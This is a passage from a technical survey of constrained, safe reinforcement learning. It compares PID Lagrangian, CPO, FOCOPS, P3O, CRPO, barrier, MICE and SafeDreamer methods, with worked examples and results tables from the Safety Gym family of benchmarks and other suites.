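The proportional term, $K_P\Delta$, adds to the penalty in proportion to the current excess over the limit, and reduces it when the cost is below the limit. The multiplier can therefore start to fall before the cost has come all the way back down. In the gradual version of the courier, with small enough steps, this makes the swings die out, and the robot settles at $p = 0.625$. The term can't help the perfect learner in the table, which picks a single route unless $\lambda$ is exactly 0.1.

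The integral term, $K_I I$, is the ordinary update, which uses the accumulated past excess. The controller still needs it because the courier needs a penalty of 0.1 even when the cost is steady at the limit, and the other two terms are then zero.

The derivative term, $K_D\partial$, responds to a rising cost even if the cost is still below the limit, and can therefore act before a violation happens. The maximum with zero sets the term to zero when the cost is falling, so it never discourages the agent from becoming safer.

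With invented settings of $K_P = 0.01$, $K_I = 0.001$ and $K_D = 0.02$, a limit of 25 and an accumulated excess of 100 after the first row, three successive updates might look like this:

| Average cost | Proportional | Integral | Derivative | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (unchanged) | 0.05 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.150 |
| 35 | 0.10 | 0.110 | 0.10 | 0.310 |
| 20 | −0.05 | 0.105 | 0 | 0.055 |

With the ordinary update, the penalty would be the integral column alone, which hardly changes. The full controller doubles the penalty when the cost rises and removes most of it when the cost falls below the limit.

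With the ordinary update, Stooke and colleagues saw the cost overshoot the limit or swing in most Safety Gym environments. A faster update reduced the swings, but the agents earned less reward because the multiplier jumped between extremes and interrupted their learning of the task. Adding the proportional term kept the multiplier steadier. In all four environments they examined in detail, this lowered the total excess over the limit during training across a wide range of strengths of the integral term. On a task where a four-legged robot presses buttons, the derivative term prevented overshoot and slowed the rise in cost as it approached the limit.

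The right strengths depend on the units of the reward. If the courier earned 100 and 60 instead of 10 and 6, it would need a multiplier of 1 instead of 0.1, and the multiplier would take much longer to reach that value with the same step size. Stooke and colleagues correct for this by rescaling the cost's influence on the policy to match the reward's. Their learning curves were then nearly identical whether they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

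### Corrections beyond PID

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) updates the multiplier with a controller that estimates whatever is disturbing the cost and compensates for it, and shows that the ordinary and PID updates have the form of special cases of this method. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead calculates the multiplier by solving a small optimisation problem on a fixed batch of recorded episodes. Constrained Policy Optimization, which Ray and colleagues tested, also calculates a new penalty at every update.

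Another approach is to correct the policy directly. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that in Lagrangian methods, a cost above the limit changes the multiplier first and the policy only afterwards. Its algorithm adds a component to the policy update that pushes the policy towards the limit, whether its cost is above or below it.

*CSPO* keeps the ordinary multiplier but strengthens it temporarily during a violation. Let $g$ be the excess of cost over the limit and $\nabla g$ its gradient, which measures how strongly the cost responds to changes in the network's parameters. The effective multiplier is

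$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = \lambda + \alpha\,\frac{\max(0,\,g)}{\lVert\nabla g\rVert^2}$$

The formula is derived from the smallest parameter change that would remove a fraction $\alpha$ of the violation if the cost were linear in the parameters. Suppose the violation is 10 and $\alpha$ is 0.3. The extra penalty is 0.75 if the cost gradient has length 2, but only 0.03 if it has length 10. A full step with either penalty would cut the violation by 3, because a steeper cost needs a much smaller parameter change. A fixed extra penalty would reduce the violation too little in the first case or too much in the second. The correction is zero whenever the agent is within its limit, so it leaves the solutions of the original problem unchanged.

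The paper compared the method with 11 others on nine simulated tasks, with a limit of 25 and five random seeds. It was the only one of the three Lagrangian variants below that kept its average cost within the limit on every task:

| Algorithm | Tasks within the limit | PointGoal: return and cost | HalfCheetah: return and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CSPO* | 9 of 9 | 23.8 at 23.7 | 2,008 at 15.5 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 5 of 9 | 21.8 at 22.0 | 1,841 at 24.6 |
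| PPO with PID control | 5 of 9 | 6.4 at 25.1 | 2,798 at 24.2 |

Some of the failures were tiny, such as the PID controller's cost of 25.1 on PointGoal. The evidence that the gradient scaling matters is mixed. APPO, which penalises the squared violation without that scaling, got a reward of 23.1 on PointGoal, almost as much as *CSPO*, though the difference was larger on some other tasks. *CSPO* used an $\alpha$ of 0.3 for navigation and 0.85 for locomotion, and acknowledges that the best value depends on the task. It also says that the gradient estimates may become unreliable when costs are rare or change abruptly.

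### Why neither update wins everywhere

*Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) is the largest direct test of multiplier updates. Its March 2026 version covers 2,480 training runs on eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a later suite in the style of Safety Gym. In four tasks, a simple robot moves around a flat surface while avoiding hazards. In the other four, a walking or running robot must keep to a speed limit.

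For each task, they first trained agents with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10. Plotting return against cost for these agents gives an estimate of the *Pareto frontier*, the highest return available at each level of cost. They then set two cost limits per task and compared the ordinary update, the PID update and the fixed multiplier that seemed best for that limit. Every setting had ten random seeds and every run lasted 35 million steps. The results are averages over the last 5% of training, and four of the tasks show how much they vary:

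| Task | Cost limit | Ordinary update: return and cost | PID update: return and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 10 | 6.6 at 9.1 | 22.3 at 27.5 |
| PointGoal1 | 25 | 22.8 at 25.5 | 24.7 at 30.8 |
| PointButton1 | 10 | 0.5 at 7.8 | 3.8 at 15.6 |
| PointButton1 | 25 | 5.6 at 26.7 | 5.4 at 24.9 |
| Hopper | 25 | 1,683 at 24.5 | 1,444 at 26.6 |
| Hopper | 400 | 1,683 at 357.8 | 1,713 at 347.5 |
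| Ant | 25 | 3,387 at 27.8 | 3,332 at 18.6 |
| Ant | 400 | 2,727 at 323.5 | 2,204 at 376.7 |

On PointGoal1 with a cost limit of 10, the PID update achieved more than three times the return of the ordinary update, but its cost was nearly three times the limit. Comparing returns alone would therefore wrongly favour the PID update. Its cost was almost the same under a limit of 25, so the stricter limit had little effect on it.

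If we count only methods whose average cost was within the limit, the ordinary update did better than the PID update on six of the eight tasks at the stricter limit. At the looser limit, the PID update did better on five tasks and the ordinary update on two, and neither met the limit on PointGoal1. Across all 16 combinations of task and limit, the ordinary update stayed within the limit in 12 and the PID update in nine.

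Spoor and colleagues attribute these reversals to the shape of the frontier, whose slope is the return the agent gains for each extra unit of cost. On PointCircle1, the frontier is steep up to a cost of about 20 and nearly flat beyond it, so limits of 10 and 25 pose quite different problems. The ordinary update did slightly better at the limit of 10, and the PID update did better at 25.

The method's derivation suggests a likely mechanism. The best policy for a given $\lambda$ lies where the frontier's slope equals $\lambda$. If the frontier is almost straight near the limit, a tiny change in $\lambda$ changes the cost a lot. The courier is the extreme case, because its whole frontier has a slope of 0.1, so the cost jumps from 40 to 0 as $\lambda$ passes 0.1. Where the frontier bends sharply, even a large change in $\lambda$ hardly affects the cost. A controller that adjusts $\lambda$ strongly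 enough for the bend will therefore overcorrect on the straight part, and changing the cost limit can move the agent from one part to the other.

The reversals are more frequent because researchers disqualify any method whose average cost is even slightly above the limit, regardless of its reward. On PointGoal1 with a limit of 25, the ordinary update failed because its average cost was 0.5 too high, about one standard deviation across its runs.

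Some of the results reflect poor learning rather than the limit. Any policy that is feasible at a limit of 25 is also feasible at 400, so a looser limit can't reduce the best possible return. Yet both updates produced lower returns on Ant at the looser limit. On Hopper, the ordinary update ended with the same return at both limits but about 15 times the cost at the looser one. The measured frontier for Hopper also becomes steeper again above a cost of about 300. The true frontier can't do this in theory, because an agent could get a higher return at the same average cost by mixing policies from either side of the point where it steepens.

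Even with the best multiplier known in advance and held fixed, the agent met the cost limit in only nine of the 16 settings. On PointCircle1, its average cost was 4.75 against a limit of 25, which Spoor and colleagues attribute to the smoothing they used when estimating the frontier. Results for a given multiplier also varied widely between seeds.

The comparison is weaker evidence about PID control in general because it tests only one setting, with $K_P$ and $K_I$ both at 0.0001 and no derivative term. Spoor and colleagues describe this as the most common configuration in practice, but the ordinary update used a much larger step size, 0.035. *CSPO* reports almost the opposite failure on PointGoal, where its PID agents stayed close to the limit of 25 but earned a reward of only 6.4. Those runs were less than a third as long and used much smaller networks. Results like these reflect tuning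 as much as the form of the update.

Spoor and colleagues recommend testing every algorithm at several limits, chosen from both steep and flat parts of the frontier, such as 15 and 40 for PointGoal1. They also point out that individual runs differ. On HalfCheetah with a limit of 400, the ordinary update had an average cost of 315 and a standard deviation of 191 across ten runs, so a run one standard deviation above the average would have a cost of about 506. They ask whether engineers should train with a stricter limit than the one the agent has to meet.

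## Trust regions, fixed penalties and other constrained methods

Under a Lagrangian method, the agent may try many unsafe policies before it reaches a safe one. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, tried to keep every policy close to the limit, even during training. Before each update, their algorithm, CPO, estimates how far the policy can change without pushing the expected cost over the limit.

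### How CPO chooses a step

Nobody can measure a new policy's cost without running it, so CPO estimates it from episodes recorded under the current policy, $\pi_k$. The *cost advantage* $A_c(s,a)$ is how much more future cost an action leads to in a state than the current policy does on average. The reward advantage $A_r(s,a)$ is the same for reward. The next policy is the solution of

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_k,\, a \sim \pi}\big[A_r(s,a)\big]$$

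$$\text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_k,\, a \sim \pi}\big[A_c(s,a)\big] \le d, \qquad \bar{D}_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) \le \delta$$

Here $J_c$ is the total discounted cost. The last condition uses the *KL divergence*, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero if they are identical. CPO averages it over the states that the current policy visits. The policies within $\delta$ of the current policy form the *trust region*.

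The step has to be small because the estimate combines the new policy's actions with the old policy's states. For example, the robot that faces two junctions might now enter a hazard, at a cost of 1, if it turns left at both. It currently turns left half the time at each, for an average cost of 0.25. If it turned left 60% of the time, the estimate would be 0.35 and the true cost 0.36, because the robot would also reach the second junction more often. If it always turned left, a change five times as large, the estimate would be 0.75 and the true cost 1, so the error would be 25 times as large.

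Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on how much harm this error can do. If CPO solves the problem above exactly, the new policy satisfies

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest average cost advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy's actions have in any state. The bound is very loose. With the experiments' values of $\gamma = 0.995$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the second term is about 5,600 times $\epsilon$. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total can't exceed 200 anyway, so with a cost limit of 10 the bound rules nothing out unless $\epsilon$ is below about 0.034. It explains why smaller steps are safer, but an engineer couldn't use it to predict the overshoot.

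A stricter version of the update, which replaces the trust region with penalties on changing the policy, would keep every policy feasible if the first one is. Achiam and colleagues decided against it because the steps would be too small when $\gamma$ is close to 1.

### Linear estimates and the recovery step

Even the looser problem is too hard to solve directly for a neural network. CPO therefore treats the return and cost as linear functions of the network's parameters, and the KL divergence as a quadratic one. Let $x$ be the change in the parameters, $g$ and $b$ the gradients of the return and cost, and $c$ the current cost minus the limit. The matrix $H$ describes how strongly changes in the parameters alter the agent's choices. The problem becomes

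$$\max_x\; g^{\top}x \quad \text{subject to} \quad c + b^{\top}x \le 0, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}x^{\top}Hx \le \delta$$

and, when some step meets both conditions, its solution is

$$x = \frac{1}{\mu}\,H^{-1}(g - \lambda b)$$

The multiplier $\mu$ sets the length of the step, and $\lambda$ is again the weight on cost. CPO calculates $\lambda$ from scratch at each update, so $\lambda$ doesn't lag behind the cost as it does in a Lagrangian method.

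For example, suppose a policy has two parameters, and $H$ and $\delta$ limit each step to a length of at most 1. Each unit of the first parameter adds 3 to the return. Each unit of the second adds 4 to the return and 1 to the cost.

| Current cost | Step | Predicted change in return | Predicted change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 below the limit | (0.6, 0.8) | +5 | +0.8 |
| 0.6 below the limit | (0.8, 0.6) | +4.8 | +0.6 |
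| 0.6 above the limit | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | −0.6 |
| 1.5 above the limit | (0, −1) | −4 | −1 |

In the last row, no step of length 1 can bring the cost back within the limit. CPO then takes a *recovery step*, which reduces the cost as fast as possible and ignores the return. In every case, CPO ends by shortening the step, if necessary, until the estimates from the recorded episodes meet the original conditions.

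### What weakens the guarantee

Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, list three sources of error in these calculations. CPO uses only a finite sample of episodes, and its linear and quadratic formulas are approximations. It also approximates the effect of the inverse of $H$ instead of calculating it, because $H$ has as many rows as the network has parameters. Any of these errors can take the policy over the limit, and the recovery steps that follow don't always work well.

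Achiam and colleagues added a safety margin for this reason. They trained a second network to predict the probability that the agent would enter an unsafe state within the next few steps, and added this probability to the cost. They also had to tune the estimates of the cost advantage, because a poor setting exaggerated the cost gradient for the more complex robots and led CPO to take unsafe steps.

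### The 2017 experiments

In the Circle task, a simulated robot earned reward for running round a wide circle, but each step outside a strip narrower than the circle incurred a cost of 1. In the Gather task, it earned a reward of 10 for each apple it collected and incurred a cost of 1 for each bomb. Achiam and colleagues trained a simple point robot and a four-legged "ant" on both tasks, and a humanoid on Circle only. CPO brought the cost close to the limit in all five cases.

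A Lagrangian method usually finished training within the cost limit but often exceeded it earlier. On the Circle task with the ant robot, it looked safe until the robot learned to run, at around update 350, when the cost spiked. Fixed penalties did worse on the same task. With a penalty of 1 per unit of cost, the agent incurred huge costs, and with a penalty of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

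These results were good evidence against fixed penalties but weaker evidence against Lagrangian methods, since Achiam and colleagues tried only two step sizes for the multiplier. In four of the five cases, the main comparison also used a cost that included the safety margin. In a separate test on the true cost, CPO without the margin came close to meeting the limit, and adding the margin removed almost all of the remaining excess. CPO's weaknesses later became clear in Safety Gym, and Achiam writes that this prompted the move to PID control of the multiplier.

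### Simpler ways to enforce the limit

FOCOPS, the algorithm that Zhang and colleagues introduced, first works out the ideal action probabilities and only then adjusts the network. If the current policy is feasible, the ideal next policy is

$$\pi^*(a|s) = \frac{\pi_k(a|s)}{Z(s)}\,\exp\left(\frac{A_r(s,a) - \lambda A_c(s,a)}{\mu}\right)$$

where $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a robot drives fast or slowly with equal probability. Driving fast has a reward advantage of 1 and a cost advantage of 2, and driving slowly has −1 and −2. If $\mu = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.25$, the ideal policy drives fast 73% of the time. If $\lambda$ rises to 1, that falls to 12%.

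FOCOPS then trains the network to imitate this ideal policy, which removes the need to invert $H$. CPO's bound on the worst violation still holds for the ideal policy, but the network only approximates that policy. In practice, Zhang and colleagues also keep $\mu$ fixed and update $\lambda$ with the ordinary Lagrangian rule, so the penalty can lag again. *CSPO* accordingly describes FOCOPS as a primal-dual method, the family that includes Lagrangian methods.

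P3O, short for penalized proximal policy optimization, doesn't learn a multiplier at all. It uses a penalty that is zero until the average cost exceeds the limit:

$$J_r(\pi) - \kappa\,\max\big(0,\; J_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

This penalty can single out the courier robot's best mixture of routes, which no fixed penalty per unsafe step could do. With $\kappa = 0.2$, the mixture scores 8.5, always taking the short route scores 7, and always taking the long route scores 6. With $\kappa = 0.05$, always taking the short route scores highest, at 9.25, so the robot breaks the limit. The designer needs a $\kappa$ above the Lagrange multiplier, which is 0.1 here but usually unknown.

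CRPO chooses one objective for each update, without using a multiplier or penalty weight. If the estimated cost is within the limit plus a small tolerance, it updates the policy only to increase the return. Otherwise it updates the policy only to reduce the cost. Suppose the courier takes the short route half the time, and each update changes that share by five percentage points. With a limit of 25 and no tolerance, its average cost rises from 20 to 22, 24 and 26, and then alternates between 24 and 26. Half of the later policies therefore exceed the limit, but only by 1. Switching between objectives can make neural network training unstable, according to *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

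OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, a set of benchmark results for a software library, allows a direct comparison of several methods after 10 million training steps with a cost limit of 25:

| Algorithm | Speed-limit tasks within the limit | Navigation tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | 6 of 6 | 0 of 8 |
| FOCOPS | 5 of 6 | 1 of 8 |
| P3O | 4 of 6 | 0 of 8 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 5 of 6 | 3 of 8 |
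| PPO with early termination | 6 of 6 | 8 of 8 |

The differences between the first four rows are less certain than they look. On PointGoal1, for example, P3O had an average cost of 31.1 with a standard deviation of 80. But CPO's navigation results are hard to attribute to chance, because its average cost was between 28.8 and 48.9 on all eight tasks.

The method in the last row simply ends an episode when the total cost reaches the limit, yet it earned more reward than PPO-Lagrangian on all eight navigation tasks. On five of them its average cost was exactly 25.00 with no variation, which suggests that the test episodes also stopped at the limit. These scores are therefore only meaningful where stopping is safe, which it would not be for a courier that reaches its cost limit halfway across a crowded square and still has to get out.

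### Acting before the limit is reached

Yang and colleagues' algorithm, Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization, uses a *barrier*, a penalty that grows as the cost approaches the limit from below. If $x$ is the estimated cost minus the limit, the penalty is

$$\varphi_\tau(x) = \begin{cases} -\frac{1}{\tau}\log(-x) & \text{if } x \le -\frac{1}{\tau^2} \\[4pt] \tau x - \frac{1}{\tau}\log\frac{1}{\tau^2} + \frac{1}{\tau} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

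The slope of this curve acts as the Lagrange multiplier. With $\tau = 1$, the slope is 0.1 when the cost is 10 below the limit, 0.5 when it is 2 below, and 1 when it is 1 below or anywhere higher. A pure logarithm would become infinitely steep at the limit, so the second line extends the curve with a constant slope.

The barrier makes the agent stop short of the limit. The courier settles where the barrier's slope, the penalty per unit of cost, is 0.1. With $\tau = 1$, its average cost is 15 and its return is 7.5. With $\tau = 10$, its cost is 24 and its return is 8.4, close to the optimum of 8.5. The return it gives up is exactly $1/\tau$. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' theorem, which bounds the duality gap by $1/\tau$ for each constraint, plus a term for a bonus that encourages exploration near the limit. A very small $\tau$ fails in the same way as a small $\kappa$ in P3O. With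 $\tau = 0.05$, the slope never reaches 0.1, so the courier always takes the short route.

In tests on four robots with speed limits, the algorithm kept the average cost within the limit every time:

| Robot and cost limit | Proactive method: return and cost | TRPO-Lagrangian: return and cost | FOCOPS: return and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 250 | 1,342 at 239 | 1,307 at 259 | 1,152 at 254 |
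| Walker, 333 | 3,572 at 313 | 2,785 at 295 | 3,084 at 386 |
| Ant, 465 | 3,752 at 449 | 3,444 at 467 | 3,388 at 443 |
| HalfCheetah, 450 | 3,747 at 432 | 3,303 at 515 | 3,111 at 518 |

These limits are very loose, because Yang and colleagues set them at half the cost of an agent trained without a limit. Results at these limits don't show how the barrier would perform at a limit of 25, where there is much less room to keep the cost below the limit.

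Yang and colleagues also state that their method has less total violation over training than Lagrangian methods, by a margin that grows without bound. If violation means cost above the limit, this can't be true of every problem, because a Lagrangian run that eventually stays within its limit has a finite total, and no method can improve on that by an unlimited margin.

### Why agents return to hazards

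A barrier still relies on an accurate estimate of the cost, and most of the algorithms above learn that estimate from their own recent episodes. CPO collects new episodes for each update, and Yang and colleagues' algorithm discards its stored episodes after each update. Suppose a policy hits a hazard in one episode in 100, and each update uses 50 episodes. About 60% of updates will use data that contains no cost, so nothing in that data discourages the agent from moving closer to the hazard.

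As the agent learns to avoid a hazard, the critic trains on fewer examples of it and may start to underestimate its cost. The agent then returns to the hazard, incurs the cost and has to learn to avoid it again. An agent whose only evidence of danger is its own recent violations therefore has to keep committing them. It can avoid this by storing old violations, learning a model from them or getting the information from someone else.

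Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, show that critics also tend to underestimate costs. Suppose two actions both have a true future cost of 10, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low. If the agent picks the action with the lower estimate, that estimate will be 8 three times out of four and 12 otherwise, for an average of 9, because the choice favours actions whose costs are underestimated. Gao and colleagues compared the critics' estimates with the average cost of 1,000 real episodes and found consistent underestimation in both CPO and PID Lagrangian training.

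Their method, MICE, stores states in which the agent incurred a cost, and adds an extra cost to any state that resembles them. If $l_i$ is the distance from the current state to the $i$-th of its ten nearest neighbours in the memory, the extra cost before rescaling is

$$c^I = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{0.001}{l_i^2 + 0.001}}$$

This value is about 3.2 if all ten distances are 0, 0.95 if they are all 0.1, and 0.1 if they are all 1. MICE multiplies the value by a factor that rises when the critic underestimates costs and falls when it overestimates them.

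Gao and colleagues tested MICE with a cost limit of 25, six random seeds and 10 million steps. They report that it never exceeded the limit during training on four speed-limit tasks. It also reduced violations on four navigation tasks, with returns similar to or better than those of the other methods. Adding a constant to the cost estimate didn't work as well. A constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3, so the benefit doesn't come from caution alone.

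MICE also has a tighter bound than CPO, because the extra cost leaves a margin below the limit. But the factor shrinks towards zero over training so that the estimates can converge, and the margin shrinks with it. The memory holds states from the previous policy, which limits how long it can keep a record of a hazard that the agent has learned to avoid. For driving, where unsafe examples are too expensive to collect, Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory from existing recordings, so that the agent could learn about crashes without having them.

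### Planning in a learned model

A *world model* is a network that predicts the results of an action, so an agent can try a dangerous action in the model instead of the world. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) trains such a model on stored episodes, including old ones, to predict future states, rewards and costs.

One version of SafeDreamer plans before every action. It generates about 500 sequences of 15 actions and predicts the reward and cost of each. If enough of them have a predicted cost within the limit, it ranks those by reward. Otherwise it ranks all the sequences by predicted cost, lowest first, much like CPO's recovery step. It then generates new sequences similar to the best ones, repeats this for six rounds and carries out the first action of the resulting plan. A faster version trains an ordinary policy on imagined episodes, with a Lagrangian penalty, and doesn't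 plan while acting.

On five navigation tasks where the agent saw only camera images, the faster version earned rewards similar to those of LAMBDA, an earlier method with a world model, at 94.3% lower cost. That figure describes the agents after 2 million steps of training, not the violations along the way. Huang and colleagues also compared SafeDreamer with DreamerV3, which uses a similar world model but ignores costs:

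| Task | DreamerV3: return and cost | SafeDreamer: return and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Car-Racing, cost for skidding | 775 at 580 | 763 at 0.04 |
| FormulaOne, avoiding barriers and fences | 32.2 at 56.4 | 25.3 at 0.43 |

Safety barely reduced the return in the first task but reduced it by a fifth in the second. In a driving simulator, SafeDreamer reached its destination in all ten tests, with an average cost of 2.2. PPO with penalties built into the reward arrived 72% of the time, with a cost of 14.1. Training and testing used the same road, so these tests don't measure how well SafeDreamer would drive on another.

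World models have their own errors. Huang and colleagues usually set the cost limit at 2 for the camera tasks, because the model predicts a small cost even in completely safe states, and a limit of zero could have ruled out every plan. The model also has to learn from real examples what a hazard looks like, so it reduces the number of violations an agent needs but can't eliminate them without outside data.

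### What each method guarantees

CPO, FOCOPS and MICE have bounds that apply to each training update, but the bounds concern idealised calculations. All the guarantees below are about average cost.

| Method | Guarantee | Main assumptions | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | Cost is at most the limit plus a term that grows with the step size | A feasible step exists, and CPO solves the update exactly | After each update |
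| FOCOPS | Same bound as CPO | The current policy is feasible, and the network matches the ideal policy | After each update |
| P3O | The penalised problem has the same solution as the constrained one | $\kappa$ is above the Lagrange multiplier | At the optimum |
| CRPO | Excess cost and lost return both shrink towards zero | Finitely many states, accurate cost estimates, and a final policy drawn from those that were within the tolerance | Over many updates |
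| Proactive method | Duality gap of at most $1/\tau$ per constraint, plus the exploration allowance | Exact solution of the barrier problem | At the optimum |
| MICE | CPO's bound minus the total extra cost | Same as CPO | After each update |
| SafeDreamer | None, though costs were near zero in tests | An accurate world model | Measured after training |

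## What the benchmark environments measure and what they have found

The guarantees for these algorithms rest on idealised calculations, so researchers learn how the algorithms behave mainly by testing them in simulation. Before 2019, most papers used their own tasks and scoring rules, which made results hard to compare. Leike and colleagues' gridworlds covered many safety problems, but only one gridworld dealt with avoiding harm during training. Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym as a common set of tests, and several later suites have reused its hazards, its cost limit of 25, or both.

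### Inside Safety Gym

Each test places one of three simulated robots in a cluttered area. Point moves on a flat plane, with one control for turning and one for driving forwards or backwards. Car has two separately driven wheels, which it must coordinate even to go straight. Doggo has four legs with three controls each, and must learn to walk before it can do anything useful.

The robot has one of three tasks. In Goal, it goes to a marked circle, which then moves somewhere else. In Button, it presses whichever of several buttons is lit. In Push, it moves a box into a marked circle. It earns reward for completing the task and smaller amounts for progress, such as getting closer to the goal.

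The robot can incur a cost from five kinds of object. *Hazards* are circles on the ground that the robot can drive across. *Vases* are small blocks that move when the robot hits them, and *pillars* are fixed. *Gremlins* move quickly, so the robot has to keep out of their path. A wrong *button* is easy to confuse with a goal because it may become the right one a moment later.

The robot detects these objects with simulated lidar, a ring of sensors that respond to nearby objects. Each sensor responds to only one kind of object, so the robot doesn't have to work out whether it is approaching a vase or a pillar, which a real robot would usually have to do.

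Every combination of robot and task comes in three levels. Level 0 has no unsafe objects, level 1 has some, and level 2 has many. The 18 environments at levels 1 and 2 make up the safety benchmark. The simulator rearranges the objects at the start of each episode, so an agent can't succeed by memorising one safe route.

The 2019 experiments used episodes of 1,000 steps, a cost of 1 per unsafe step and a cost limit of 25, although the limit isn't part of Safety Gym.

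### How Safety Gym ranks agents

Safety Gym experiments report the average return, the average total cost and the cost rate. Ray and colleagues defend the cost rate even though it can't distinguish a run with steady costs from one whose costs fluctuate.

Their ranking rule puts every agent that exceeds the limit below every agent that meets it. Between two agents that meet the limit and have had equal training, one ranks higher if it is better on return or cost rate and at least as good on the other. If one has the higher return and the other has the lower cost rate, the rule doesn't rank them.

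Under this rule, small differences in cost near the limit matter a lot. An agent with a return of 30 and an average cost of 25.1 ranks below one that stands still and has a return and cost of 0. Ray and colleagues are more lenient when they compare algorithms across many environments, accepting violations "within noise of zero".

To average over environments, they divide each result by the result for PPO trained without a limit. The violation score is

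$$\frac{\max(0,\; J_c - d)}{J_c^{\text{PPO}} - d}$$

Suppose the cost limit is 25 and PPO has an average cost of 105, which is 80 above the limit. An agent with a cost of 45 is 20 above the limit, so it scores 0.25, and any agent at or below 25 scores 0. A run well below the limit doesn't offset one that exceeds it. Runs with costs of 5 and 45 average 25, but their average violation score is 0.125. A small positive score may therefore come from variation around the limit.

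### The first results

Ray and colleagues trained the Point and Car robots for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million, with three random seeds per environment. TRPO in the table is an older algorithm that, like PPO, keeps each policy change small. All figures are relative to PPO without a limit:

| Algorithm | Return, all 18 | Violation, all 18 | Return, Doggo only | Violation, Doggo only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
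| PPO, no limit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.00 | 0.021 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.018 | 0.05 | 0.019 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 1.07 |

The Lagrangian methods removed nearly all of the excess cost, while CPO left more than half of it. This contradicted the 2017 experiments, in which CPO brought the cost close to the limit on every task. Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's result to its approximation errors and infer that Safety Gym is harder than the earlier tasks. They also left out the network that had given CPO a safety margin, but this probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because CPO had come close to the limit in 2017 even without it.

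The Lagrangian methods also lost most of the return, especially in the more crowded environments. PPO-Lagrangian's relative return was 0.35 at level 1 and 0.13 at level 2. These numbers don't show how much of the loss was necessary, because nobody has calculated the best feasible return in Safety Gym.

On the Doggo robot, PPO-Lagrangian's return rounded to zero. Someone who saw only the violation scores would think it had learned to control the robot safely, when it had learned almost nothing useful. PPO without a cost limit learned to walk and do the tasks with the same robot. The constrained algorithms could do some of the tasks with the simpler Point robot, but failed when they had to learn walking and safety together.

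### What later suites count as a cost

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extends Safety Gym with new robots, camera images and tasks in which several agents control different parts of one body. It keeps the costs for entering hazards and hitting objects, and adds costs for crossing a wall and moving too fast. In another group of tasks, one robotic hand throws a ball to another. A cost of 1 applies at each step in which a forefinger joint, which can normally bend 20 degrees either way, bends more than 10 degrees.

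Two other suites also use simulated robots. The tasks in safe-control-gym include balancing a pole on a cart and flying a small drone, and researchers can set limits on the robot's inputs and states. Bullet-Safety-Gym is another collection of navigation tasks.

Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025), in *HASARD*, built six scenarios from the video game Doom, in which the agent sees only a first-person image. The costs often reflect how serious the event was:

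| Scenario | What earns reward | What counts as a cost |
|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | Delivering weapons | Carrying too much weight, in proportion to the excess |
| Remedy Rush | Collecting health items | Each harmful item collected |
| Collateral Damage | Shooting distant enemies | Each neutral character killed |
| Volcanic Venture | Collecting items | Health lost by standing in lava |
| Precipice Plunge | Descending a cave | Health lost in falls |
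| Detonator's Dilemma | Blowing up barrels | Neutral characters killed, plus a fraction of the agent's own injuries |

These costs carry more information than a 0 or 1, but they still leave out some harms. In Collateral Damage, a rocket that wounds a neutral character without killing it adds no cost.

*SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on industrial planning rather than robotics, in nine environments that include power generation, chemical blending and stock control. Costs arise when a plan overfills a store, switches a generator on or off too soon, or produces a blend outside its specification. In several environments, the simulator replaces an impossible action with a possible one and adds a cost that grows with the size of the correction. A high total cost may therefore mean that the agent keeps proposing impossible plans rather than that it causes harm.

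Tasks within this suite also differ in what they count as reward and what they count as cost. Failing to meet electricity demand reduces the agent's reward when it schedules generators, but is a cost when it decides where to build them. The agent can therefore accept a blackout in the first task if it saves enough fuel, but has to keep blackouts within a limit in the second.

Ramanujam and colleagues also use a limit of 25, although their costs measure things quite different from unsafe steps. This limit is convenient for comparing algorithms on one task, but it doesn't represent the same degree of safety across suites.

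### When a low cost comes from doing little

The Doggo result recurred in Safety-Gymnasium. On three of the four Doggo tasks, Ji and colleagues found that PPO-Lagrangian kept its cost near zero but earned less than a tenth of unconstrained PPO's return. On one of these, pushing a box, CPO also had zero cost but earned 46% of PPO's return, so PPO-Lagrangian had failed to find a much better safe policy.

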